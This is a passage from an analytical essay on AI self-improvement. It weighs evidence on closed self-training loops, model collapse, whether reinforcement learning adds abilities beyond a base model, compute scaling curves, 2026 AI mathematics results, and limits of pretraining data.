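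These remedies have mostly produced a higher and longer plateau, though, and don't clearly make the gains continue. R-Quest had gained 5.47 of its 5.75 points by the best of its first five rounds, so rounds six to ten added only about 0.3 points in total. R-Diverse did less well when other researchers tested it. Its developers found a lead of 3.5 points over R-Zero's best result, but Li, Huang and colleagues found a lead of only 0.7. In Wang and colleagues' 15-round runs, R-Diverse eventually declined too.

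R-Quest, R-Diverse and Prism are not strictly closed either, because each uses a little outside information at the point where R-Zero uses none. R-Quest's standard for what is invalid comes from labels by GPT-5.6-Sol, R-Diverse uses a separate model to write its programs, and Mishra drew Prism's map of mathematics from about 12,500 existing problems.

### Loops that kept going

The best evidence for P2 comes from arithmetic. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with only 14 million weights. Transformers are the kind of neural network behind most language models. The model's first task was addition with the digits written in reverse, so that it could work out each digit and carry as it wrote the answer.

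The model first trained on two million correct addition examples of up to 16 digits. In each later round, a program generated 50,000 problems that were one digit longer, and the model answered them and trained on its own unchecked answers. After 84 such rounds, it could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

By the definition used here, this is a closed loop apart from the initial examples, and its gains held steady or grew. As the model progressed, it could handle more digits beyond the lengths it had trained on, so the researchers could speed up the process by adding several lengths per round. They used the true accuracy on test problems to decide how many to add, which a real closed loop couldn't do. Pretrained models with one and three billion weights progressed even faster.

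The loop works because the model is nearly always right about the next step. If each round's answers were 1% less accurate than the last, only about 43% would be correct after 84 rounds, compared with 92% if they were 0.1% less accurate. On harder tasks the first attempts weren't good enough, and the researchers saw what they call an error avalanche, in which mistakes in one round's data cause more mistakes in the next. Addition with digits in the normal order broke down within ten rounds. A model that had learned to multiply five-digit numbers scored 13.7% on six-digit ones after seven rounds.

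Simple filters fixed both. Wrong answers were often too short, so the researchers discarded any that were much shorter than the longest in the batch. With that filter, accuracy on normal addition stayed above 98% up to 70 digits. For multiplication, they also trained five models separately and kept only answers on which at least four agreed. In one set of problems, this vote raised the share of correct answers from 31% to 93.3%. With both filters, the models learned to multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly.

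Filtering worked by keeping most errors out of the training data. Errors that got in stayed there, and the models got worse at those problems as they saw the wrong answers again. The models could often still learn the general rule if the errors were rare enough.

Unlike the addition models, the model in Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025) has no ready-made supply of problems. It writes its own, as R-Zero's questioner does, but its problems are about short programs, which a code interpreter runs. Each problem asks the model to predict a program's output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The model gets no reward for writing a problem that it always or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so it is highest for problems that the model rarely solves.

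Such a reward would backfire in R-Zero, where a broken question looks like a hard one. The interpreter removes that danger by rejecting programs that crash and running each program twice to catch those with random results, so every remaining problem has a definite answer.

A model with seven billion weights began self-training with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Its average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. Most of the gain came from mathematics, which it hadn't practised. A model with three billion weights gained 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model appeared to level off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones kept improving.

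Wang and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for 15 rounds on a model with four billion weights and report that its performance also rose, levelled off and declined, so it isn't evidence of endless improvement either. An interpreter guarantees that the answers are right, but it doesn't prevent the model from repeatedly posing the same kind of problem.

The experiments differ in three important ways:

| Experiment | Are the problems valid? | Are the training answers right? | Does the supply of new problems last? | Result |
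|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Yes | Only as far as the model can tell | No, the same puzzles each round | Nearly stalled by round three |
| R-Zero | Less and less often | Only if the most common answer is | No, the questions repeat | Peak in round three or four, then decline |
| R-Quest | More often, thanks to outside labels | Only if the most common answer is | Longer than in R-Zero | Small gains after round five |
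| Reversed addition | Yes | Almost always | Yes, numbers can always be longer | Steady gains for 84 rounds |
| Absolute Zero | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | Large gains, but decline in a 15-round run |

Only reversed addition has a "yes" or nearly so in all three columns. It is also the task where one short rule, learned from correct examples at the start, covers every later problem. This supports P2, but only a narrow version of it. Adding 100-digit numbers requires the same steps as adding 16-digit numbers, only more of them, whereas proving a new theorem may need an idea that no easier theorem required. Nobody has a way to order research mathematics problems by difficulty in steps as small and regular as adding one digit.

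### Model collapse

The best-known argument against repeated self-training is model collapse. Suppose, for example, that a model trains on 100 texts, one of which is about falconry. It learns the exact share of each topic and writes 100 new texts, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of the new texts is about falconry is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the topic is lost permanently, because no later model will have a text about falconry to train on.

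Common topics also drift up or down by chance until they disappear or take over. Let $V$ be the chance that two texts picked at random have different topics. With $N$ texts per round, the expected variety after $t$ rounds is

$$V_t = V_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^t$$

For $N = 100$, half the variety is gone after 69 rounds, even though no round involves a mistake. The loss comes entirely from learning from a finite sample in each round.

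Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made the effect widely known in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text written by the previous one. Later models were worse at predicting real text, and their own writing eventually became repetitive nonsense. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

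Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the result depends on throwing old data away. When they kept the real data and added each generation's text to it, collapse did not occur. The falconry example shows why. If all the old texts stay and each round adds 100 new ones, round $t$ reduces the expected variety only by a factor of

$$1 - \frac{1}{N(t+1)^2}$$

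because the new texts are a shrinking part of the whole. For $N = 100$, the total loss is about 0.6%, even after infinitely many rounds, and falconry can't disappear because the original text is still there.

Keeping old data is easy, and developers have good reason to do it. Lee and colleagues kept their two million correct examples in the training data throughout. Model collapse in its original form is therefore a weak objection to P2. But keeping old data only helps a model avoid getting worse. If the model just adds unselected text of its own to that data, there is no reason to expect it to improve.

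Selection, which the basic example leaves out, can make the model better. Suppose we replace the falconry text with the one correct proof among 100 attempts. Copying at random will probably lose the proof eventually, but a proof checker that keeps only correct proofs will raise its share from 1% to 100% in a single round. Variety also falls sharply in this case, but that is intended, so a loss of variety is not always a bad sign. It was a bad sign in R-Zero's later rounds because accuracy fell too.

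Newer impossibility arguments rest on similar assumptions. Zenil (2026) makes the boldest one. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* considers repeated self-training in which the share of outside data falls towards zero, and concludes that the model must lose variety and drift from the truth. This is plausible if nothing from outside ever corrects the model, and R-Zero's decline looks rather like it.

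But the assumption rules out most of the interesting cases. As AlphaGo Zero showed, a checker can supply the outside signal even if the program generates all of its own data. Zenil also argues that imperfect checkers lead to a similar collapse. This is a more serious worry, since most checkers outside mathematics and programming are imperfect. But the speed of the collapse must depend on how often the checker is wrong and whether the model can find the checker's mistakes. The addition models learned the rule despite a fair number of wrong answers.

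*Learning from Synthetic Data: Limitations of ERM* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower case, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is the standard approach of choosing whatever fits all the training examples best on average. If some of those examples are an earlier model's mistakes, fitting them well is harmful. This is a sound reason not to mix synthetic text into training data indiscriminately, but it doesn't apply to methods that discard or down-weight doubtful examples, as nearly all the methods in this section do.

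### From small models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with between one and 14 billion weights, and the addition model was smaller. Leading companies' models are far larger, and several results suggest that size helps. Qi and colleagues' loop barely improved their smallest model, but for their largest it nearly matched training with an answer key. Absolute Zero's gains more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest, and R-Zero's decline was slower in the larger of two models. A stronger model might also detect when a question lacks a condition, which would remove one cause of the decline without outside labels.

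Part of this may be an artefact, because the smallest model solved only 8% of the puzzles and may not have got past the cold-start problem. Extra size might help much less once a model has. The three studies of R-Zero also overlap, since they all saw the collapse in the same base model. But Wang and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in one of Meta's Llama models and in programming tasks, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to Qwen.

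We can learn more from the failures about why self-training breaks down than about how many rounds it can last. R-Zero rewards questions that split the solver's answers, and that reward will favour broken questions in a model of any size unless something detects them. But a model with four billion weights is a poor guide to whether the decline will begin in round four or round 40 in other models. The successes generalize more easily. If a model with 14 million weights can improve at addition for 84 rounds, a closed loop need not always stall after three.

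Companies also have little reason to run a strict closed loop, because they can afford code interpreters, proof checkers, human experts and fresh problems. The missing experiment is a long closed loop on a large model. Qi and colleagues trained their 12-billion-weight model for only one round, and no closed loop that ran for five or more rounds used a model with over eight billion weights.

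## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities the base model lacked

Premise P3 is that self-training gives a model abilities that neither the base model nor the human record contained. The closed loops described so far provide little support for this. For example, the model mostly became more reliable at the logic puzzles it could already sometimes solve.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a fairer test, because an automatic check replaces the model's own doubtful judgement. If this training adds no new abilities, training in which the model marks its own work is unlikely to add any either. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether training with verifiable rewards adds any.

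### Base models with hundreds of attempts

The best-known sceptical result comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving both versions many attempts at each problem, up to 1,024 in some tests. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to competition problems. They also tested programming and questions about images, using starting models that had already had some post-training.

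With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than their base models on every benchmark. As the number of attempts grew, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts. Two models with especially strong training began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and still lost the lead. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

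A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number after bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Each model had solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is an even less plausible explanation because a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

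The base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. Training had increased the number of problems with a success rate near 100%, but also the number with a success rate of zero. One would expect this from sharpening, which moves probability towards answers the model was already likely to give.

Yue and colleagues tried several changes, but none let the trained models keep their lead over the base model. Making the trained models' output more random helped slightly, so a loss of variety explains only part of the decline. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight also helped a little. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave much the same results.

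For all six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A self-training method that only made rare successes reliable, without adding any new ability, would therefore still have a lot of room to improve these models.

One part of the case is weaker. To show that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning, the researchers measured how well the base model predicted that reasoning. It did so about as well as it predicted its own more typical answers. But they tested only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. The measure is also an average per token, so a base model might predict every line of a long solution fairly well and still almost never write the whole thing.

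A small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on its outputs, solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, on a much larger base model. The result shows that a small model can acquire abilities from another model, but it doesn't show how DeepSeek-R1 got them.

### Longer training

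Results from ProRL, a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2025, however, suggest that reinforcement learning can create abilities the base model lacked. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL as prolonged training on a mix of reasoning tasks. Training a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps took 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for one hour). The model learned solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks.

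Yue and colleagues mostly trained their models for less time and on a narrower range of problems than ProRL did. Their main mathematics models practised on two standard sets of school and competition problems, and one of their programming models trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. They leave open whether more training would eventually take a model past its base. ProRL also includes several measures to stop a long run from going wrong, such as controls on the variety of the output, occasional resets, and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The penalty alone is probably not enough, because when Yue and colleagues added one to their own training, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell sharply.

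The choice of tasks may matter more than the number of steps. A model with 1.5 billion weights presumably fails at many puzzles that it can learn to solve with good training, whereas a base model with 32 billion weights has already been trained on a great deal of competition mathematics. If so, both findings could be right for the models tested.

The disagreement continued in 2026. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* treats the narrowing as a real effect of this kind of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base if the model practises on problems in a planned order, called a curriculum.

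### What it means to say a model can't solve a problem

With a success rate of $p$ per attempt, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, so an even chance of success requires

$$k = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{0.693}{p}$$

| Success rate per attempt | Pass@256 | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 23% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 6,931 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | about 693,000 |

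A test with 256 attempts can barely distinguish the last two rows from zero. A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate as high as 1.2% on it, at the usual 95% confidence level. This weakens both the claim that ProRL's base model could never have solved a problem and the claim that a trained model has lost the ability to solve one.

Strictly speaking, reinforcement learning can't add anything to what a base model can write, because the model already gives every token, and therefore every possible text, some probability, however small. Yue and colleagues concede that even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. The dispute is therefore only interesting for numbers of attempts that are practical to run.

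Suppose a thief tries random codes on a safe with a six-digit combination. Each try has a one-in-a-million chance of working, so the thief needs about 693,000 tries for an even chance of opening the safe, while the owner needs only one. The thief can also open the safe, given enough time, but it would be odd to say that the owner has no ability the thief lacks.

If a checker can recognize correct answers, a model that rarely succeeds can still be useful, because it can keep generating answers until one passes. Making success routine then saves money. When there is no checker, the same improvement can make a useless model useful. For example, if the right diagnosis of a rare illness appears once in a million answers, a doctor can't read them all to find it. For the purposes of P3, it seems right to count a large enough increase in reliability as a new ability, because people will compare the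 answer a system actually gives with that of the best human expert.

This doesn't yet explain how training could find an answer that the model produces only once in a million attempts. With 64 attempts at such a problem, the chance of even one success to reinforce is about 0.006%. Training on shorter problems that use the same steps might make success more likely.

Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof with probability $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. But it solves a five-step problem 3% of the time, so 64 attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one success, and training can begin with five-step problems. If this practice raises the success rate per step to 80%, the model completes the 20-step proof 1.2% of the time, and 64 attempts have about a 50% chance of including a success. Training on the long proof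 itself might then raise the rate per step to 95%, and the model would complete the proof 36% of the time.

The base model took each step of the finished proof half the time. Yet with 256 attempts, it would find the whole proof only 0.02% of the time, while the trained model would find it almost 100% of the time. For a proof of 100 steps, the base model's chance is about $10^{-30}$ per attempt, so it could not find the proof by sampling whole proofs with any realistic amount of computing power.

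The addition model described earlier, which progressed from 16 to 100 digits, is a nearly pure example of this. The same reasoning implies that the method works only if the same steps recur in harder problems and the model had a realistic chance of finding each step. If a proof depends on a definition that the model would propose once in a billion attempts, and no easier problem rewards anything like it, practice on short proofs won't help much.

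### How gains grow with computing power

Khatri and colleagues studied how far reinforcement learning can take a model when money is a smaller obstacle. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on mathematics problems, measured the average success rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

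Here $R_C$ is the success rate after using computing power $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting rate. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing power needed for half the total gain, and $B$ determines how steep the curve is. If $B$ is 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, training achieves 50% of the total gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at twice that amount and 94% at four times.

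The curve predicted long runs well. For a model with eight billion weights, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The actual results followed the extended curve closely. A larger model was just as predictable when they extended a fit from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000.

The ceiling depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. The software that generates answers and the software that adjusts the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, which disrupts learning. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches of problems and a different formula for turning rewards into weight changes also raised it. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it too, although progress was slower at first. Some training methods that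 looked better early on had lower ceilings.

A larger model helped most clearly. It outperformed the eight-billion-weight model with a sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning.

Once the researchers had combined all the good choices, though, undoing any one of them usually affected the speed of learning more than it affected the ceiling. The fitted ceiling also varied by about two points between identical runs. It is a rough estimate that depends on the whole training setup, so a run that reaches its ceiling has not necessarily reached the limit of the base model.

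These results also don't prove that there must be a ceiling. A success rate can't exceed 100%, and the formula has a plateau built in. The model and the set of training problems were fixed too, so new problems or a better base model could start another curve. For P3, a further difficulty is that the curves track average success rather than pass@k, so a model's average could rise smoothly towards its ceiling while the range of problems it can solve shrinks.

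The formula also makes the gain ratio harder to interpret. If each round of training adds the same amount of computing power, each late gain on this curve is only slightly smaller than the one before. The ratio $q$ therefore gets ever closer to 1, even though the total gain stays below the ceiling. Even a late $q$ of 0.98 would be weak evidence that much improvement remains.

Newer work suggests that most developers won't see the top of the curve. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only late in training, at budgets that few projects reach. Before that, a simpler formula fits about as well:

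$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \ln(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Each doubling of computing power then adds the same number of points. Both formulas fitted the data almost perfectly, and in mathematics both predicted results reliably up to twice the computing power used for the fit. Predictions were less reliable for programming and planning. Microsoft AI designed the reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1 around steady logarithmic gains over many thousands of steps.

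When gains are logarithmic, steady improvement requires exponentially more computing power. If each doubling adds three points, a rise from 40% to 70% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much computing power. Developers could manage the first few doublings because they started from a low base. Khatri and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without human examples, used 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75% as much as its pretraining. Fewer than five doublings would bring it level with pretraining. OpenAI increased its computing power for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3, which amounts to more than three doublings.

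### GPT-4o and o3

Most of the models in these studies are small. For large models, the most informative comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that they had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, the losses are similar because OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. If so, nearly all of the 22-point gain came from later training and the longer reasoning it made possible.

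Epoch AI finds that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its own version of such an index rose by 14 points a year. Models without this kind of training improved by six points a year. The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 therefore equals about a year and a half of progress at the faster pace, or more than three and a half years at the slower one.

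Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the figures that support the point:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
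| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than the other three, which probably explains its ten-point lead over GPT-4o, but it still scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller mismatch between loss and score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

The pattern extends to models with public weights. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. When two base models predicted text equally well, the reasoning model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. That is 52% of the best open models' yearly improvement (plausible range 35% to 75%). Reinforcement learning does not account for all of this gain, since developers also improved their training examples and may have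 distilled stronger models.

These comparisons show that what happens after pretraining matters a great deal. They don't settle the dispute about pass@k, because the index would rise whether o3 had gained new abilities or had only become reliable at what its base model could do once in 10,000 attempts. Pachocki takes something like the second view and describes most later methods as "harnessing" intelligence that pretraining created. A direct test would be to give GPT-4o's base model many thousands of attempts at problems that o3 usually solves.

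I would be wrong to treat the two views as equally useful for forecasting, however.

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task, as in the 20-step proof, so a model that only "harnesses" its base model better may finish work that the base model would almost never finish.

### Mathematics in 2026

The evidence on the other half of P3, which concerns the human record, has changed completely within a year. By September 2026, AI systems could solve nearly all of FrontierMath. Those problems have known answers, so a high score shows only that a system can match the mathematicians who wrote them. Open problems are a stricter test, because nobody had a solution for a model to learn.

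On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros in a certain strip lie on its centre line. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver at the strip's edges, and the new 199-page proof excludes them from a quarter of the strip. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, settled the full hypothesis on November 20.

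djbinder recalls that a few years ago people were mocking the best models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put them level with the world's best school students. By December 2026, djbinder was calling such systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems.

These systems did more than make millions of guesses until a checker accepted one. An average result in OpenAI's release took about three hours of ordinary computing for a ChatGPT Pro user, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, almost all the results came from a single agent with a single prompt. The zeta function result was an exception to the standard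 procedure. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, the kind that trial and error is most likely to find. The model did fail often, since OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems.

A proof that no human had found is new, but it is less clear whether the ability to find it is also new, because the proofs rely heavily on human ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. The trick and two papers that use it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The zeta function paper's stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

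This resembles the earlier example in which familiar steps add up to an unfamiliar proof. Human mathematicians mostly work the same way, so it would be unfair to hold that against the models, and Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do many new things. For mathematics, then, the part of P3 about the human record is true in the sense that matters for the argument, because the systems solve problems that the best experts had tried and failed to solve.

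It is much harder to tell which part of the training was responsible, because OpenAI's base models had also improved a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but a huge leap from there to GPT-6.2. A model that proves a theorem in late 2026 may therefore have succeeded because of a better base model, more reinforcement learning or both. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 avoids this problem, but o3 did not prove famous theorems.

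None of these results came from a system known to be a closed loop. The models were trained on human mathematics, including the papers whose techniques they reused. Mathematics also has unusually good external checkers. Complete certificates for the proof checker Lean accompany 42% of OpenAI's results. These certificates don't show how the model was trained, but a developer with such a checker has good reason to use it in training too.

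OpenAI has not released the model, and it published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. Outsiders can't tell how much of the training data the model wrote, who or what judged it, or how many rounds there were. A professional mathematician also worked with the models on the Riemann hypothesis, so it is uncertain who did what in the final proof.

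## Limits of data and compute in pretraining

According to P4, there is enough data and computing power for all the rounds needed to reach superhuman ability. A closed loop needs no new human text, because the model writes its own training text. But when the gains from one base model level off, developers need a better base model to continue, and pretraining a better one has usually taken more text and chips than pretraining the previous one did.

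### What more text buys

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the best-known formula for pretraining loss. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The three terms add up to the loss:

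- $E$ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite training text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure whether "I really like" continues with "chocolate" or "cheese".
- $A/N^\alpha$ is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of weights. The fit gave $A = 406.4$ and $\alpha = 0.34$.
- $B/D^\beta$ is the extra loss that comes from having seen a limited amount of text. The fit gave $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

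The small exponents make progress expensive. Training on $k$ times as much text divides the data term by $k^{0.28}$, so halving it requires

$$k = 2^{1/0.28} \approx 12$$

times as much text. Halving it again takes another factor of 12, or about 140 times the original amount. The model term is a little cheaper, since 7.7 times as many weights halve it. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so halving both terms takes roughly 90 times as much computing power.

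In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked these constants against data reconstructed from a figure in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted the data poorly. The table compares the two sets of constants by applying them to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-weight model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Re-estimate |
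|---|---|---|
| Loss that no model can remove ($E$) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla's extra loss from limited size | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Chinchilla's extra loss from limited text | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Exponent for text ($\beta$) | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Text needed to halve the data term | 12 times | 6.7 times |
| Computing power needed to halve both terms | 91 times | 49 times |

With the new constants, extra text is considerably more effective, but there is less left to gain from it. The re-estimate is also more consistent with the original paper's practical advice to increase weights and text in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight.

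With either set of constants, the formula describes one training method applied to one mixture of text. A better method or better text changes the constants and can lower the whole curve. So the formula shows how much size must increase to make progress when nothing else improves, but developers have always made other improvements too.

### How much human text there is

Villalobos and colleagues (2022) made the most widely cited estimate of the supply of training text in *Will We Run Out of Data?* They first expected developers to use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026. In their 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. The forecast changed partly because carefully filtered web pages proved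 about as useful as curated collections, and partly because training on the same text several times can still improve a model.

In 2024, Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of that stock. Newer models probably use much more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) write that companies train leading models on up to 100 times as much text as the formula recommends for their size. This wastes computing power during pretraining, but the resulting model is smaller and cheaper to run, both for customers and for generating the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs. At 100 times the recommended amount, a model with 100 billion weights would train on 200 trillion tokens, or two thirds of the estimated stock.

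The estimate covers only public text. Companies also have private documents, recordings, and logs of people working with their models. Some of this may be more useful per token than another trillion words from the web, but the law and contracts with customers limit what developers can do with it.

### Reading the same text again

Developers who run short of text can use it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, with up to nine billion weights, to find out how much this helps. If a model makes $k$ passes through $U$ tokens of text, they estimate that this is worth

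$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-(k-1)/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R^* \approx 15.4$$

tokens of fresh text. The value of each further pass falls exponentially:

| Passes through the text | Worth this many times the text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Four passes over the same text are nearly as good as one pass over four times as much text, but after 40 passes, further repetition adds almost nothing. Combined with the original scaling law, this implies that halving the data term would take about 20 passes, or about eight with the re-estimated constants. No number of passes could reduce the term to a quarter under either set of constants.

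These figures assume ordinary training methods. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how a developer should train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power, and found that ordinary methods were far from the best possible. With too many passes or too many weights, a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. The researchers delayed this by strengthening weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero during training. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one.

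They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. With all these changes, training on 200 million tokens gave about the same results as training on a billion had before, a 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency. Running several models at once takes a lot of compute, but a single model trained on the group's output kept 83% of the benefit at an eighth of the size.

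In a more surprising result on self-training, a model trained on a mix of the original text and text generated by another model of the same size predicted new text better than that other model did. This is a small piece of evidence for P1 within pretraining, because no stronger teacher was involved.

All of this took place on a tiny scale. Llama 3.1 was trained on almost 80,000 times as many tokens. The claim that the savings persist with more text is an extrapolation. If they do, the existing stock of text would be as useful as a stock about five times larger seemed to be. That would help P4 considerably, because computing power has been growing much faster than the supply of text.

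### Text that models write

Models can also write pretraining text. A model that rewrites an encyclopedia can make the existing facts easier to learn, but it can't add new ones because of the data processing inequality discussed earlier.

*Kimi K2* (Moonshot AI, 2025) compares repeating training texts with rewording them. A model trained for ten passes over a set of factual texts answered 23.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. When it was instead trained once on each of ten differently worded versions of the texts, it scored 28.9%. The rewording probably made it harder to memorise the sentences and easier to learn what the versions had in common.

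Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for a much broader comparison in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Web text that a model had rephrased was no better than ordinary web text when used alone. But a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster on large amounts of data. Textbook-style text did worse when used alone, because it lacked much of the variety of real writing. The successful mixtures were mostly human text, so there was little danger of model collapse.

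They also found that text from models with more than about eight billion weights was not consistently better for training than text from models of that size. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the data company DatologyAI similarly found that most of the benefit of using a larger model to rewrite text was reached by three billion weights. If a better model doesn't produce better training text, it can do little to improve its successor in this way, and the loop stops after one round.

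This probably applies to rewording much more than to other kinds of writing. A small model can turn a web page into clear questions and answers about as well as a more capable one can. But only a capable model can solve a hard mathematics problem, so the writing model's ability matters a great deal when developers add checked solutions to the next model's pretraining text. Leading companies have not made public how much they gain from such text.

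### Better text or better methods

Patel and Han tried to find out how much of the past progress in pretraining came from text and how much from the design of models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a typical published recipe for building a model and a typical public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, held about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, drew on far more of the internet, and its developers filtered it with a program that predicts which text will make a model perform better.

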